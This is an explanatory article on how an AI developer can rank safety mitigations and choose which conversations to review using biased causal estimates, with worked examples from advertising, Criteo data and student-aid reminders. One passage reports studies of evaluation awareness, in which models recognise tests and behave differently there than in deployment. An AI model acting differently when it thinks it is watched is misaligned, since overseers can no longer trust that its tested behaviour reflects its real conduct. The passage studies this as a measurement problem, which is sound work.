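# Choosing AI safety interventions without precisely estimating their effects

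## When a biased estimate still gives the right order

AI developers add mitigations to limit the harm their systems do. A filter blocks dangerous requests before they reach the model, or dangerous answers before they reach the user. A safety fine-tune trains the model further to refuse dangerous requests. Under a monitoring policy, staff or software watch how people use the system and step in when something looks wrong. Each of these is an intervention, an action taken to change an outcome. Causal inference, the study of what interventions do, developed in medicine, economics and marketing long before chatbots.

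Most of that study is meant to estimate the size of an effect. A developer that can pay for only one mitigation has the narrower question of which one to pick.

The size of an intervention's effect is hard to measure well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict how risky a system will be in the real world. An update to the previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), attributed some of the uncertainty about safeguards to a shortage of shared metrics for how they perform in practice. So the developer's estimates will be wrong, probably systematically. Whether that matters depends on how the estimates are used. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy is unsuitable for checking a baggage limit, but it will still show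 which of two suitcases weighs more.

### Effects, estimands and bias

Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 40 of every 100 harmful requests, and its developer can afford only one of a filter, a fine-tune or a monitoring policy. For each mitigation, each request has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the mitigation in place and Y(0) without it. The effect is the difference between the averages of Y(1) and Y(0) over the same requests. Suppose the filter truly prevents 20 of the 40 harmful answers, the fine-tune 15 and the monitoring policy 8. Regret is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one available, so choosing the fine-tune over the filter gives a regret of 5 harmful answers per 100 requests.

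A doctor never sees both potential outcomes, because a patient either takes the drug or does not. A developer can see more, because it can replay a stored request with the filter on and again with it off, but it cannot replay how the person would have reacted. Someone who met a refusal might have rephrased the request and tried again, and the stored log does not record that.

The estimand is the exact quantity a measurement is meant to estimate. "Harmful answers prevented per 100 harmful requests, across all users" is one estimand, and "the same, among people who keep trying after a refusal" is another. The filter could do better than the alternatives on the first and worse on the second. *Best for which estimand?* (2026) compares statistical methods on simulated data with known true effects. Which method did best depended on the target estimand, even though each causal method came close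 to the true value of its own estimand. Scoring them all against a single "true" value would have made the differences between estimands look like bias.

An estimate can differ from the true value of what it measures because of variance or bias. Variance is the scatter caused by which requests happened to be sampled, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Bias is the error that remains however much data of the same kind the developer collects.

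Confounding is the best-known source of bias. Suppose the developer monitors only accounts that already look suspicious. Those accounts would get 12 harmful answers per 1,000 conversations without monitoring, and they get 9 with it. Unmonitored ordinary accounts get 3. Comparing the two groups makes monitoring appear to add 6 harmful answers per 1,000 conversations, when it actually prevents 3, because the groups already differed before monitoring began. Data from another million conversations would make the estimate more precise without correcting this bias. Assigning monitoring at random would remove it, but the developer would have to leave some suspicious accounts unmonitored.

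In *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) argue that unobserved confounding need not ruin a decision, although they write that researchers in causal inference often treat it as "the kiss of death".

### The order condition

Let the filter's true effect be *a* and the bias in its estimate *p*. Let the fine-tune's true effect be *b* and its bias *q*. The two estimates are then *a* + *p* and *b* + *q*, and the filter comes out ahead when *a* + *p* > *b* + *q*. Rearranged, that is

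*a* − *b* > *q* − *p*.

The left side is the filter's true lead, and the right side is how much bias favours the fine-tune. The better option still ranks first as long as its true lead is larger than the bias against it. The individual sizes of *p* and *q* don't matter.

| Harmful answers prevented per 100 requests | Filter | Fine-tune | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 20 | 15 | 8 |
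| Every estimate 10 too high | 30 | 25 | 18 |
| Every estimate half the true value | 10 | 7.5 | 4 |
| Filter 2 too low, fine-tune 6 too high | 18 | 21 | 8 |

The shared shift in the second row could arise if the developer compares all three mitigations with the same wrong baseline, say 50 harmful answers when the true number is 40. The halved estimates could come from a judge (the person, rule or model that decides whether an answer is harmful) that misses half of all harmful answers, provided it misses the same share under every mitigation. Both errors are large, but neither changes the order. The errors in the last row are smaller but do change it, because they differ between the options and the differential bias of 8 is larger than the filter's lead of 5. Such a bias could arise if the fine-tune's training data resembled the test.

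The condition also limits how much a wrong choice can lose. If bias alone reverses the order of two options, the better option's true lead must be smaller than the differential bias, and that lead is the regret from choosing the worse one. Sampling noise aside, a developer that can argue its tests favour no option over another by more than 3 points will lose at most 3 points by following them.

Differential bias can arise even in a well-run study. Lal (2024), in *Does Regression Produce Representative Causal Rankings?*, gives an example using linear regression, a standard method. The population splits evenly into two groups. Treatment 1 has an effect of −3 in the first group and +3 in the second, so its average effect is 0. Treatment 2 has effects of −2 and +3, an average of 0.5, so it is better. But treatment 1 went to only 1% of the first group and half of the second, while treatment 2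 went to half of the first group and 1% of the second.

A regression that adjusts for group weights each group by *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share that received the treatment, rather than equally. This puts about 96% of the weight on the group where that share was one half, which is the group that benefits in the case of treatment 1 and the group that is harmed in the case of treatment 2. The regression estimates are 2.77 for treatment 1 and −1.81 for treatment 2, so the worse treatment appears far better. Treatment 2's true lead is 0.5, and the differential bias is about 5.1. The example has no unmeasured confounding; the bias arises because the regression averages over a different mix of people for each treatment.

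Lal calls the example contrived, and in four of five simulated designs the regression's order largely agreed with that of a method that corrects the weights. The order is safe when a treatment has the same effect on everyone, or when its effects are unrelated to who received it. Lal also says the order is safe when people select into both treatments because they expect to gain from them, since the two biases then have the same sign. But biases with the same sign can still reverse the order if they differ enough in size. If the better treatment leads by 4, but its estimate is 1 too high and the other's is 6 too high, the worse treatment will appear better.

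In one AI safety study, changing the test format reversed the order of two models, though the study did not compare mitigations. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models the same test items as both multiple-choice and open questions. Some items measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to think. In multiple-choice form, GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy 57.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 42.1% of the time. In open form, the figures were 60.0% and 75.0%. The change of format raised GPT-5.2's score by 2.9 points and Claude's by 32.9, which turned GPT-5.2's 15-point lead into a 15-point deficit. The two formats also used different scoring methods, and Gringras attributes the gap to measurement rather than to any change in how safe the models are. These data don't show which order is right.

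On a second benchmark, which measures social bias, all five models scored 3.3 to 9.2 points higher in open form. That looks more like a shared shift, but GPT-5.2 still moved from last place to above Llama 4. The margin was two responses out of 120, so the change in order may be due to chance.

When the options are AI models, there is another reason to expect bias to differ between them. Safety benchmarks rely on what *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) calls a silent assumption, that behaviour under test is a reliable guide to behaviour in deployment. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Models differ in how often they recognise tests and in how they react, so the resulting errors may not cancel when the models are compared. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which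 Claude Opus 4.6, when questioned after the interaction, identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, against 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But the newer model brought up the subject unprompted less often (2.3%, against 11.0%), so anyone relying on unprompted remarks would have concluded that it recognised tests less often. The same paper cites experiments in which researchers altered models' awareness of being tested, and the size and direction of the change in safety-related behaviour varied from model to model.

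The developer in the example can defend the assumption of a shared shift more easily when comparing two filters than when comparing a filter with a fine-tune. A fine-tune changes the model and may change how readily it recognises a test, whereas a filter outside the model does not affect this.

### Adding sampling noise

So far the estimates have had bias but no random error. Random error makes the estimated lead vary from sample to sample around the true lead minus the differential bias, and the standard error measures how much it varies. If the estimated lead is normally distributed, the chance of picking the worse option is the area under the curve below zero.

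Suppose the filter's true lead over the fine-tune is 5 points. A small randomised trial gives an unbiased comparison with a standard error of 6 points, so it wrongly puts the fine-tune ahead about 20% of the time. A large set of usage logs gives a comparison with a standard error of 1 point but a bias of 2 points against the filter. Its estimates centre on a lead of 3 points, which is three standard errors above zero, so it puts the fine-tune ahead only about 0.1% of the time. The logs are far better for choosing between the two mitigations, even though most people would call the trial the better study and its estimates of the lead are right on average.

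If the bias in the logs is instead 6 points, the estimates centre on −1 and the developer picks the wrong option about 84% of the time. Collecting four times as many logs reduces the standard error to 0.5 and raises the error rate to about 98%. Expected regret is the chance of a wrong pick multiplied by the 5 points lost. It is about 1 point for the trial. For the logs, with the original number of logs, it is less than a hundredth of a point in the first case and 4.2 points in the second. The developer can't tell from the logs alone which case applies.

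Fernández-Loría and Provost make the same comparison for the decision whether to treat a single person. They add a third possibility, a bias that happens to favour the correct decision, which makes mistakes even rarer. Such a bias is hard to plan on, because the developer would normally have to know which option is better before they could tell that the bias favours it.

When estimates are unbiased, it takes less data to learn which option is better than to measure the effects precisely. *Selecting the best system and multi-armed bandits* (2015) shows that, as long as extreme values are rare enough, the chance of selecting the wrong option falls exponentially as the sample grows, while the error in an estimated value falls only with the square root of the sample size. In the example, a trial 16 times as large would cut the standard error from 6 to 1.5 and the chance of a wrong pick from 20%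 to about 0.04%.

### How much bias would overturn the choice

In practice the developer knows only the estimated lead, not the true lead or the bias. But it can calculate how wrong the estimate would have to be to change the choice. Medical statisticians call this threshold analysis. In *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis*, Caldwell, Ades and colleagues (2016) applied it to network meta-analysis, a way of ranking many treatments by pooling trials that each compared only a few of them.

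One of Caldwell and colleagues' two examples was a pooled analysis of trials of weight-loss programmes. Low-fat diets ranked first, with an average loss of 7.88 kg more than no diet after a year, and low-carbohydrate diets were a close second. The team took the ten direct comparisons one at a time, moved each result up and down in small steps, and noted when the recommended diet changed. In six of the ten, an error of 5 kg in either direction didn't change the recommendation. But it would have changed if the trials of low-fat against low-carbohydrate diets had been biased towards low-fat diets by just 0.9 kg. If 1 kg is the largest plausible bias, bias in any of three of the ten comparisons could have changed the recommendation. In the other example, drugs for osteoporosis, the same was true of six of 16 comparisons, though the team considered its benchmark for plausible bias rather high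 for an outcome as easy to verify as a hip fracture.

These results bore no relation to the grades the same comparisons had received under the standard system for rating the quality of medical evidence. A grade describes one comparison on its own, but the comparison's importance to the choice depends on how close the leading options are and how much of the lead rests on it. *Sensitivity of treatment recommendations to bias in network meta‐analysis* (Phillippo, Dias and colleagues, 2017) calculates how biased a single result must be to overturn the choice, by dividing the estimated lead by that result's influence on the lead. If a one-point change in a study's result moves the lead by a quarter of a point, and the lead is 2 points, the result would have to be off by 8 points. The method also covers a stricter rule, under which the decision changes only if a rival wins by some minimum important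 margin.

*Digital and hybrid interventions for subacute and chronic low back pain* applies this technique to a ranking of back-pain treatments, following guidance from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. In the chatbot example, a developer whose filter leads by 7 points would have to rule out 7 points of bias in the filter's favour. People who know how the tests work would need to judge whether that much bias is plausible, because the calculation can't settle it.

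### Ranking interventions and ranking cases

Much of the theory of deciding with biased estimates is about ranking cases rather than interventions. Ranking cases means ordering people, prompts or agent actions by how much one intervention would help each. For example, an advertiser with one advert and a million potential customers wants to show it to the people it will sway most. A developer choosing between a filter, a fine-tune and a monitoring policy is instead ranking interventions by their effects on the same population. The same developer ranks cases when its staff can review 500 conversations a day and it has to choose which ones.

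In *Causal Scoring* (2022), Fernández-Loría and Loría say that scores for the advertiser's problem order the effects correctly if one case scores higher than another exactly when its effect is larger. The score need not estimate the effect. It is enough that some hidden trait explains how both vary from case to case, and that both rise and fall with it. In *The Amenability Framework* (2025), they call this trait amenability, a person's tendency to be influenced. Their standard example is interest in a product, which helps to explain why, in online advertising, a model that predicted only who would buy without the advert chose targets at least as well as a model of the advert's effect.

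Deciding whether to review a conversation is a choice between two options, as is deciding whether to filter or fine-tune. In both cases, the right choice depends only on the sign of the difference between the options, with costs included, so the order condition and error rates above apply to both.

The grounds for trusting a score mostly do not apply to mitigations. In advertising, one trait, interest in the product, can drive both what people buy and how they respond to an advert. A filter and a fine-tune work by different mechanisms, and no obvious trait governs both how well each one works and how badly the developer mismeasures it. Fernández-Loría and Loría also find that bias can improve a ranking when it raises the estimates of the largest effects most, as it might if the keenest shoppers are both the most easily swayed and the group whose estimates are most confounded. For that argument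 to apply here, the developer would need some reason to think its tests overstate the effect of the best mitigation most.

The same error can leave the ranking of cases correct but make the ranking of interventions wrong. Suppose the developer overstates the fine-tune's effect by 10 points on every request. The requests it helps most are still at the top of the list, but its estimated effect rises from 15 to 25 points, which wrongly places it above the filter.

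### Order, threshold and size

*Causal Post-Processing of Predictive Models* (Fernández-Loría, Hou and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things a decision may need an estimate to get right: the order of the effects, which side of a threshold an effect falls on, and the size of an effect. It treats size as the most demanding requirement. Order is usually the least demanding one for a developer comparing mitigations.

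If the developer must install exactly one of the three mitigations, and they cost the same, knowing their correct order is enough to choose. Suppose instead that company policy requires a mitigation that prevents at least 18 harmful answers per 100 requests. Only the filter actually prevents that many. If every estimate is 10 points too high, the order is still correct, but all three mitigations appear to meet the requirement.

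This is consistent with Fernández-Loría and Loría's proof that a score which orders effects correctly can also separate those above any threshold from those below it. The proof shows that a suitable cutoff on the score exists, but not where it is. Reviewers with a fixed budget hardly need to know, since they take the top 500 conversations. But applying a fixed standard requires knowing which score corresponds to 18 prevented answers, and a developer cannot know that if the size of its bias is unknown.

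The developer needs to know the size of the effect to decide whether to install the filter at all. The filter will also block some legitimate requests, and preventing 20 answers might justify that when preventing 10 would not. A bias that all three mitigations share cancels when the developer compares them with each other, but not when the developer compares one of them with installing nothing, because the effect of installing nothing is zero by definition and so doesn't contain the bias.

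## Online advertising: a non-causal model that chose better

Marketers rank cases whenever they decide who should get an advert or a discount. Many do it with a model that predicts who will buy. Uplift modelling grew out of a criticism of that habit. Someone who is certain to buy gains nothing from an advert, so the firm should predict how much the advert would change each person's chance of buying, and spend its money where the change is largest. (Despite the name, the method is unrelated to the human uplift studies of AI safety, which are experiments that measure how much access to an AI system improves people's performance at a task.)

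The criticism is based on a division of customers into four kinds. Persuadables buy only if they get the offer. Sure things buy with or without it, and lost causes never buy. Sleeping dogs would have stayed, but the offer drives them away, as when a renewal reminder prompts someone to cancel a forgotten subscription. Nobody can observe what the same customer would do both with and without the offer, so a model can only estimate the share of persuadables minus the share of sleeping dogs among people with the same recorded features. *The foundations of cost-sensitive causal classification* (2020) calls this the net effect of the treatment.

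For a chatbot developer whose staff can review only 500 conversations a day, the conversations fall into similar groups. In some, a reviewer can prevent harm by stepping in. Most would end harmlessly without review. In others, the user will get what they want whatever the reviewer does. A few go worse because of the review, such as when a reviewer cuts off a nurse who needs to know a lethal dose to avoid giving it.

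### How an uplift tree splits data

The simplest way to model uplift is to fit one ordinary model to people who got the offer and another to people who didn't, then subtract the second model's prediction from the first's. An uplift tree estimates this difference directly.

Suppose a shop sends a discount to a random half of its customers. A quarter of its customers hold a loyalty card, and 20% of cardholders buy whether or not they get the discount. Among the rest, 3% buy with it and 1% without it. An ordinary decision tree splits customers by the yes-or-no question that best separates buyers from non-buyers. In this case it splits on the card and ranks cardholders first for the discount. An uplift tree instead computes the discount's effect in the two groups each question creates, and picks the question for which the effects differ most, allowing for the size of the groups. Splitting on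 the card gives effects of 0 and 2 percentage points, while splitting on whether the customer shops by phone might give 1.4 and 1.6. The uplift tree therefore also splits on the card, but it ranks customers without one first. It then repeats this step within each group until the groups are too small to be worth splitting.

One way to build such a tree, often called a causal tree, is to replace each person's outcome with a number that equals the advert's effect on average. If a random 85% of people got the advert, a buyer who got it counts as 1/0.85, or about 1.18. A buyer who didn't get it counts as −1/0.15, or about −6.67, and non-buyers count as 0. These numbers are noisy, because one chance purchase by someone without the advert cancels more than five purchases by people with it.

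*A Comparison of Methods for Treatment Assignment* (2023), by Fernández-Loría, Provost and colleagues, cites a benchmark of 13 uplift methods on data from marketing, politics and medicine, in which no method consistently beat the others.

### Scoring a ranking

The usual test of such a ranking is the Qini curve. It requires data from a randomised experiment, including some users who were not used to train the model. The analyst sorts those users by score, highest first, and works down the list, estimating the total number of extra purchases the advert produced among the users covered so far.

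Suppose there are 20,000 such users, half of whom got the advert. In the top tenth of the list, the 1,000 users with the advert made 60 purchases and the 1,000 without it made 20, so the advert produced 40 extra purchases. Over the whole list, users with the advert made 200 purchases and those without it made 100, a gain of 100. A random order would have captured about 10 of those 100 extra purchases in the top tenth, and this ranking captured 40. The area between the curve and the straight line for a random order summarises the ranking in one number. If there are sleeping dogs at the bottom of the list, the curve peaks before the end and then falls.

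The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten doesn't change it. What the score was meant to predict doesn't matter either. *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (2021) proposes a general family of measures that share these properties, so they can be used to compare an uplift model, a risk score and a hand-written rule on equal terms.

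### The Criteo test

Criteo, an advertising platform, ran a randomised experiment and released the data as a benchmark for uplift models. The data cover 13,979,592 users, 85% of whom saw the advert. Fernández-Loría and Provost used the data to compare an uplift model with the kind of model it was supposed to replace. The uplift model was a causal tree, which estimated the advert's effect by using data from both users who saw it and users who didn't. The other model was an ordinary tree that predicted purchases. It chose better targets than the causal tree, even though it was trained only on users who hadn't seen the advert and so had no information about the advert's effect.

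A single causal tree is a weak benchmark. In 2025, Fernández-Loría and Loría repeated the comparison with boosted trees, which combine many small trees and usually predict better. They trained on 10 million users, tested on the rest and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data. Only 0.3% of users bought anything, and the advert raised the buying rate by 0.1 percentage points. They compared a model of the advert's effect on purchases, a model of its effect on website visits, and a model of the chance of buying without the advert. Among the tenth of users each model ranked highest, the advert's effect was about seven times the average. The model of buying without the advert did best, both in the top tenth and on the Qini curve, although its scores were far too high as estimates of the effect. Four other methods of estimating the effect did not beat it either.

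The non-causal model chose better because buying gives a much stronger signal than the effect of an advert on buying. For example, an advertiser might have two groups of 10,000 users and show the advert to 85% of each. In the keen group, 3% buy without the advert and 3.7% buy with it. In the indifferent group, the figures are 0.2% and 0.25%. The effects differ by 0.65 percentage points, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.5 points, so the estimates come out in the wrong order about one time in ten. The buying rates without the advert differ by 2.8 points, which is about six standard errors, even though only 1,500 people in each group don't see the advert. A model of buying will therefore almost never rank the two groups in the wrong order, and in this example the group that buys more is also the one the advert influences more.

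Criteo's data resembled this example. When Fernández-Loría and Loría divided users into fifths by predicted chance of buying, both the advert's effect and the amount by which the prediction exceeded it rose from each fifth to the next. This bias pushed the scores of high-effect and low-effect users further apart, so noise was less likely to reverse their order.

The two authors also put the trade-off into a formula. Suppose an analyst has a noisy estimate of each person's effect and a noisy estimate of a proxy, such as the chance of buying, and that the noise in both has a standard deviation of 1. True effects vary between people with a standard deviation of 1/λ, the true proxy varies with a standard deviation of λ, and the correlation between the two is ρ. The estimated proxy then follows true effects more closely than the estimated effects do whenever

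λρ > 1.

With λ = 2, the estimated effects have a correlation of 0.45 with the true effects, compared with 0.63 for a proxy with ρ = 0.7. With enough data, the effect estimates would overtake the proxy, though 10 million users were not enough at Criteo. The estimates' correlation can approach 1, while the proxy's can never exceed 0.7.

Both tests used the same data from one platform, so the rerun is not an independent replication. Fernández-Loría and Loría cite some support from elsewhere. In a 2011 study, compared with their effect on the general population, adverts had a 40% larger effect on likely new customers and up to twice the effect on past buyers. Radcliffe and Surry, two well-known advocates of uplift modelling, also concede that direct marketing in retail often seems to work best on the highest spenders.

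### Learning the decision itself

Fernández-Loría and Provost distinguish causal effect estimation, where the goal is to get the size of an effect right, from causal decision making, where the goal is to choose the right action. A model can be trained directly for the second task. *A Comparison of Methods for Treatment Assignment* tested this at Spotify, which had randomly assigned four playlist-building systems. About 87% of the 770 million observations came from the existing system and 4.4% from each of three new ones. The researchers wanted to choose a system for each listener to maximise the number of songs streamed.

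They compared three kinds of model. One predicted how many songs a listener would stream under each system, and another predicted each new system's effect relative to the existing one. The third treated the choice as a classification problem. Each record counted in favour of the system the listener had been given, weighted by the number of songs streamed divided by the chance of being assigned that system. Training rewarded the model only for picking the system with the most weight.

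Compared with giving everyone the existing system, the classification model raised streams by 3.71%, the outcome model by 2.88% and the effect model by 2.78%. The effect model chose worst even though it estimated effects most accurately. No single system, applied to all listeners, produced a significant gain. A developer could see the same pattern with two mitigations that perform equally well on average, if each works better for a different kind of conversation.

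*A Comparison of Methods for Treatment Assignment* explains the result with a simulated example in which each tree can split the population only once. With unlimited data, the tree that splits by effect has a squared bias of 0.007 and recommends the treatment for everyone, including some people who don't benefit. The tree that splits by best action has a larger squared bias, 0.019, but makes no wrong choices because none of its errors are in places where they could change the decision.

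A model of this kind only indicates which option to choose. A developer can't use it to estimate how much harm a review would prevent, so it is little use when the decision also depends on a budget or a minimum standard. Its advantage also may not hold everywhere. The same article cites simulations in which selecting models by how accurately they estimate effects generally led to better choices than selecting them by their apparent success at choosing.

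### Confounded data around a threshold

Experiments as large as Criteo's are rare. Most firms have far more data from their ordinary operations than from experiments, though the operational data is usually confounded. Fernández-Loría and Provost argue that it can support decisions as well as experimental data can, or better. In their example, a firm sends an offer to customers whose chance of buying would rise by at least 1 percentage point if they received it.

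Suppose the true effect for some group of customers is 1.5 points. A small experiment gives an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 0.5, which falls below the threshold, and so wrongly withholds the offer, 16% of the time. The firm's own records, like the chatbot developer's usage logs, are more precise, with a standard error of 0.1, but have an unknown bias. The argument turns on three scenarios for that bias:

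| Bias in the firm's records | Estimates centre on | Chance of wrongly withholding the offer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points downwards | 1.2 | 2% |
| 0.8 points downwards | 0.7 | 99.9% |
| 0.3 points upwards | 1.8 | practically zero |

An upward bias helps only with customers who should get the offer. For a group whose true effect is 0.8 points, the same 0.3-point bias would move the average estimate to 1.1, and the firm would make the offer by mistake 84% of the time. To help on both sides of the threshold, the bias has to raise the estimates of large effects and lower the estimates of small ones.

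McFowland (2022) objects in a published reply, *Commentary on “Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation”*, that in practice a firm generally can't tell whether its bias is the helpful kind or the large and opposite kind. He suggests that this may be why people prefer a smaller unconfounded dataset, whose estimates at least become reliable as data accumulate. In a comment on automated decisions, Kern and colleagues (2025) argue more strictly that nothing assures that a model trained on an estimate serves the intended goal unless assumptions about how the data arose tie that estimate to the true effect. They are right that there is no guarantee without such assumptions. A developer may still have some outside reason to believe the bias is small, but the developer is responsible for finding that reason.

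### When predicting outcomes is enough

The Criteo result raises the question of when a firm can do without effect estimates altogether. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2022), in *Causal Classification*, describe three conditions that favour predicting outcomes:

- Changing the threshold can correct part of the bias. A 10% chance of buying is a hopeless estimate of an advert's effect, but "show the advert to anyone above 10%" may still be a good rule.
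- Outcomes and effects are correlated, so that likely buyers are also easily swayed.
- Data on one of the two potential outcomes are scarce. An effect estimate often needs two predictions, each with its own noise, where an outcome model needs one.

A developer that has just started reviewing conversations has plenty of unreviewed ones and hardly any reviewed ones. It can train a model on the unreviewed conversations to predict which will end in harm. But it doesn't know whether the riskiest conversations are the ones a review would help most.

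Fernández-Loría and Loría developed the amenability framework to reason about that correlation without measuring it. In the framework, β(x) is the average effect on cases with features x, and θ(x) is the average of the quantity the score predicts, which here is the chance of harm without a review. The score has *unbiased ordering* if θ and β put all cases in the same order. It has *unbiased classification* for a given quota k if the k cases with the highest θ are also the k with the highest β. The second condition is weaker, because a score can pick the right 500 conversations but rank them in the wrong order.

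The framework assumes that effects are larger in one group than another exactly when a hidden trait, amenability, tends to be higher there. The ordering is unbiased if two further conditions also hold. *Mediation* requires that, among equally amenable cases, the features don't help predict the outcome. *Monotonicity* requires that the outcome move in only one direction as amenability rises.

The paper derives amenability for yes-or-no choices from a standard economic model. A person buys if their inclination *U* is above zero, and an advert adds a fixed push δ, so it changes the decision only for people with *U* between −δ and 0. The paper compares targeting adverts to pushing somebody into a swimming pool, where the best target is whoever stands nearest the edge without being in the water. If inclinations follow a logistic distribution, a push of 0.5 raises a 1% chance of buying by 0.6 percentage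 points, a 10% chance by 5.5 and a 44% chance by 12.4, but a 90% chance by only 3.7. The effect rises with the initial chance of buying until that chance is a little under one half, and then falls.

The turning point is at (1 − β_max)/2, where β_max is the largest effect the advert could have on anyone. If every score is below the turning point, the ranking by chance of buying is correct. At Criteo, 99% of users had a predicted chance of 16% or less, which passes this test even if the advert could raise someone's chance by 68 points. A few users scored around 70%, which fails it. The framework has a second formula for such cases. If the largest effect is 1 point and the highest score is 70%, the advertiser can still pick the right group as long as the cutoff for inclusion is below about 29%. The cutoff for the top 1% of Criteo's users is 16%, which meets that condition.

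### Choosing conversations to review

Suppose a developer's conversations on a given day include the following groups, and that a review gives each the same push away from harm.

| Conversations | Number | Harmful without review | Harmful with review | Harm prevented per 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determined users | 300 | 95% | 86% | 9 |
| Wavering users | 200 | 30% | 12% | 18 |
| Everyone else | 99,500 | 5% or less | 2% or less | about 3 at most |

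The risk score puts determined users first, although reviews help wavering users twice as much. Monotonicity fails because a 95% risk is past the turning point, and unbiased ordering fails too. With a quota of 500, the developer still reviews both groups and loses nothing, so classification is unbiased at that quota. If the quota falls to 200, all the reviews go to determined users and prevent 18 harmful conversations, while reviewing wavering users would have prevented 36. A smaller quota therefore makes errors at the top of the list matter more. The developer could remove the highest scores from the queue and suspend those accounts instead, which would also bring the remaining scores closer to meeting the condition.

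Mediation can fail even when every risk is well below one half. Suppose the chatbot's safety training works poorly in a language that none of the reviewers reads, and 40% of conversations in that language end in harm. These conversations would rank above those of the wavering users, but reviewing them would prevent no harm, because the language raises the predicted harm without making the conversations easier to put right. Marketers have met a version of this problem with discounts meant to stop customers leaving. The discounts often appeal most to people who were going to stay, so the customers most likely to leave are not always the best targets.

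The framework also assumes that the intervention seldom does harm, which is easier to accept for an advert than for a review that interrupts legitimate users. An advertiser's records show who bought, but harm from a conversation mostly happens outside the log, so the developer would have to train its risk score on a judge's verdicts. If those verdicts are noisy, the score loses the strong signal that made buying such a good proxy. Fernández-Loría and Loría say their framework suits settings where one trait drives most of the variation in effects, and that its assumptions can't be tested directly without experimental data. With reviews, a user's determination, the reviewer's skill and the availability of the same information elsewhere may all matter, and they need not be correlated.

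A developer with data on both reviewed and unreviewed conversations could instead learn the order of effects directly. *Rank-Learner* (2026) does this by comparing pairs of cases, without first estimating each effect, because ranking is easier than precise estimation. The method did well on synthetic and real benchmarks. But it assumes that the data record everything that influenced both which cases got the treatment and how they turned out, so it isn't reliable if reviewers chose conversations on a hunch.

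### Checking the choice

In a commentary on Fernández-Loría and Provost's article, subtitled *On Loss Functions and Bias–Variance Tradeoffs in Causal Estimation and Decisions*, Eckles (2022) points out that people reuse estimates. A company may use the result of one experiment to decide whether to launch a feature, and later to help decide how many engineers should work on it. A developer whose risk score picks the right 500 conversations still can't use that score to decide whether to hire more reviewers. Eckles also notes that tolerance for error depends on where the true effects lie. If many are close to the threshold, small errors will change many decisions.

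McFowland is concerned with who bears the consequences. He imagines a firm that shows an advert for a high-interest loan to anyone with more than a 50% chance of bringing in enough extra revenue. If that chance is slightly above 50% for members of a minority and slightly below 50% for otherwise identical people, the firm shows the advert only to the minority. A hard quota for reviews could single out speakers of one dialect in the same way. He adds that when a person makes the final decision, the analysis must include how that person responds to the score.

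Fernández-Loría and Provost acknowledge that a firm may be able to choose well without estimating effects, but needs causal estimates to find out how well it chose. We know that the non-causal tree performed better at Criteo only because the company showed the advert at random. In the example above, the developer could leave a random 50 of each day's 500 selected conversations unreviewed. After 100 days it could estimate the average harm prevented, about 13 per 100 reviews, with a standard error of 0.7. This takes much less data than learning how the effect varies between conversations, but it would let through about six harmful conversations a day that a review would have stopped. To compare the risk score with a different ranking, the developer would also have to review some conversations at random from further down the list.

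## Student aid reminders and five social trials: when the riskiest are not helped most

Advertisers can do well by starting with the people most likely to buy, but public services such as schools and housing agencies tend to predict who will fare worst without help and offer it to them first. Sharma and Wilder (2025), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, call this risk-based targeting and cite its use in humanitarian aid, homelessness services and early-warning systems in schools.

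Risk-based targeting is popular partly because it is easy. An agency doesn't need an experiment, only records of how people fared before the programme existed. Putting the neediest first also seems fair. But an agency that targets by risk to do the most good with limited money is assuming that its help makes the most difference to the people at highest risk. A chatbot developer makes the same assumption when it sends the riskiest conversations to its reviewers.

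### Reminding students to renew their aid

American students have to renew their application for federal financial aid every year. In 2017 and 2018 the City University of New York and ideas42, a behavioural science organisation, tested whether reminders would lead more community college students to renew by the priority deadline of 30 June. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2024) analyses the results for more than 53,000 students who hadn't renewed by February of the study year. A randomly chosen control group received only the college's usual emails. The others also received a series of emails and texts. One text told students that many people finish the form within half an hour, and another warned that they would probably pay more for college if they didn't renew.

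The reminders raised the share of students who renewed on time from 37% to 43% in 2017, and from 38% to 50% in 2018. Athey and colleagues estimated what the university would have gained by reminding only half of the students, under several rules for choosing them. They used the 2017 data, which covered 25,167 students and had the larger control group. As with the Qini curve, they didn't need a new experiment, because about half of the students any rule picks had been randomly assigned the reminders. They ranked each tenth of the students with models fitted to the other nine tenths, so that no student's own outcome could affect their rank.

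Two of the rules used the same prediction, each student's chance of renewing without reminders. One started with the students least likely to renew, as risk-based targeting would, and the other with those most likely to. Another rule ranked students by the estimated effect of the reminders, using a causal forest, which combines 3,000 causal trees. The team also tried putting the predicted chance of renewing into a simple model of the effect:

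log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α + β*t*.

Here *p* is the chance of renewing, α depends on the student's predicted chance without reminders, and *t* is 1 for students who get reminders and 0 for the rest. The push from the reminders, β, is the same for everyone, like the advert's in the swimming-pool comparison, so the model ranks students with middling chances first.

| Which half gets reminders | Share of the full gain | 95% confidence interval |
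|---|---|---|
| Least likely to renew | under a third | |
| Random half | 50% | |
| Largest effect, causal forest | 68% | 60% to 77% |
| Most likely to renew | about 70% | |
| Largest effect, simple model | about 75% | 67% to 84% |

The gain for the half of students more likely to renew is calculated by subtracting the other half's gain from the total. This implies that the reminders raised renewals by roughly 4 percentage points in the less likely half and 10 in the more likely half.

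Risk-based targeting did much worse than choosing students at random. Athey and colleagues attribute this to text messages being a weak prompt, which works best on students who were already close to renewing. Students who had dropped out by the spring also responded less, and they had less reason to apply for next year's aid. Historical records could not have shown whether to start with the students at highest or lowest risk, because nobody in them had received these reminders.

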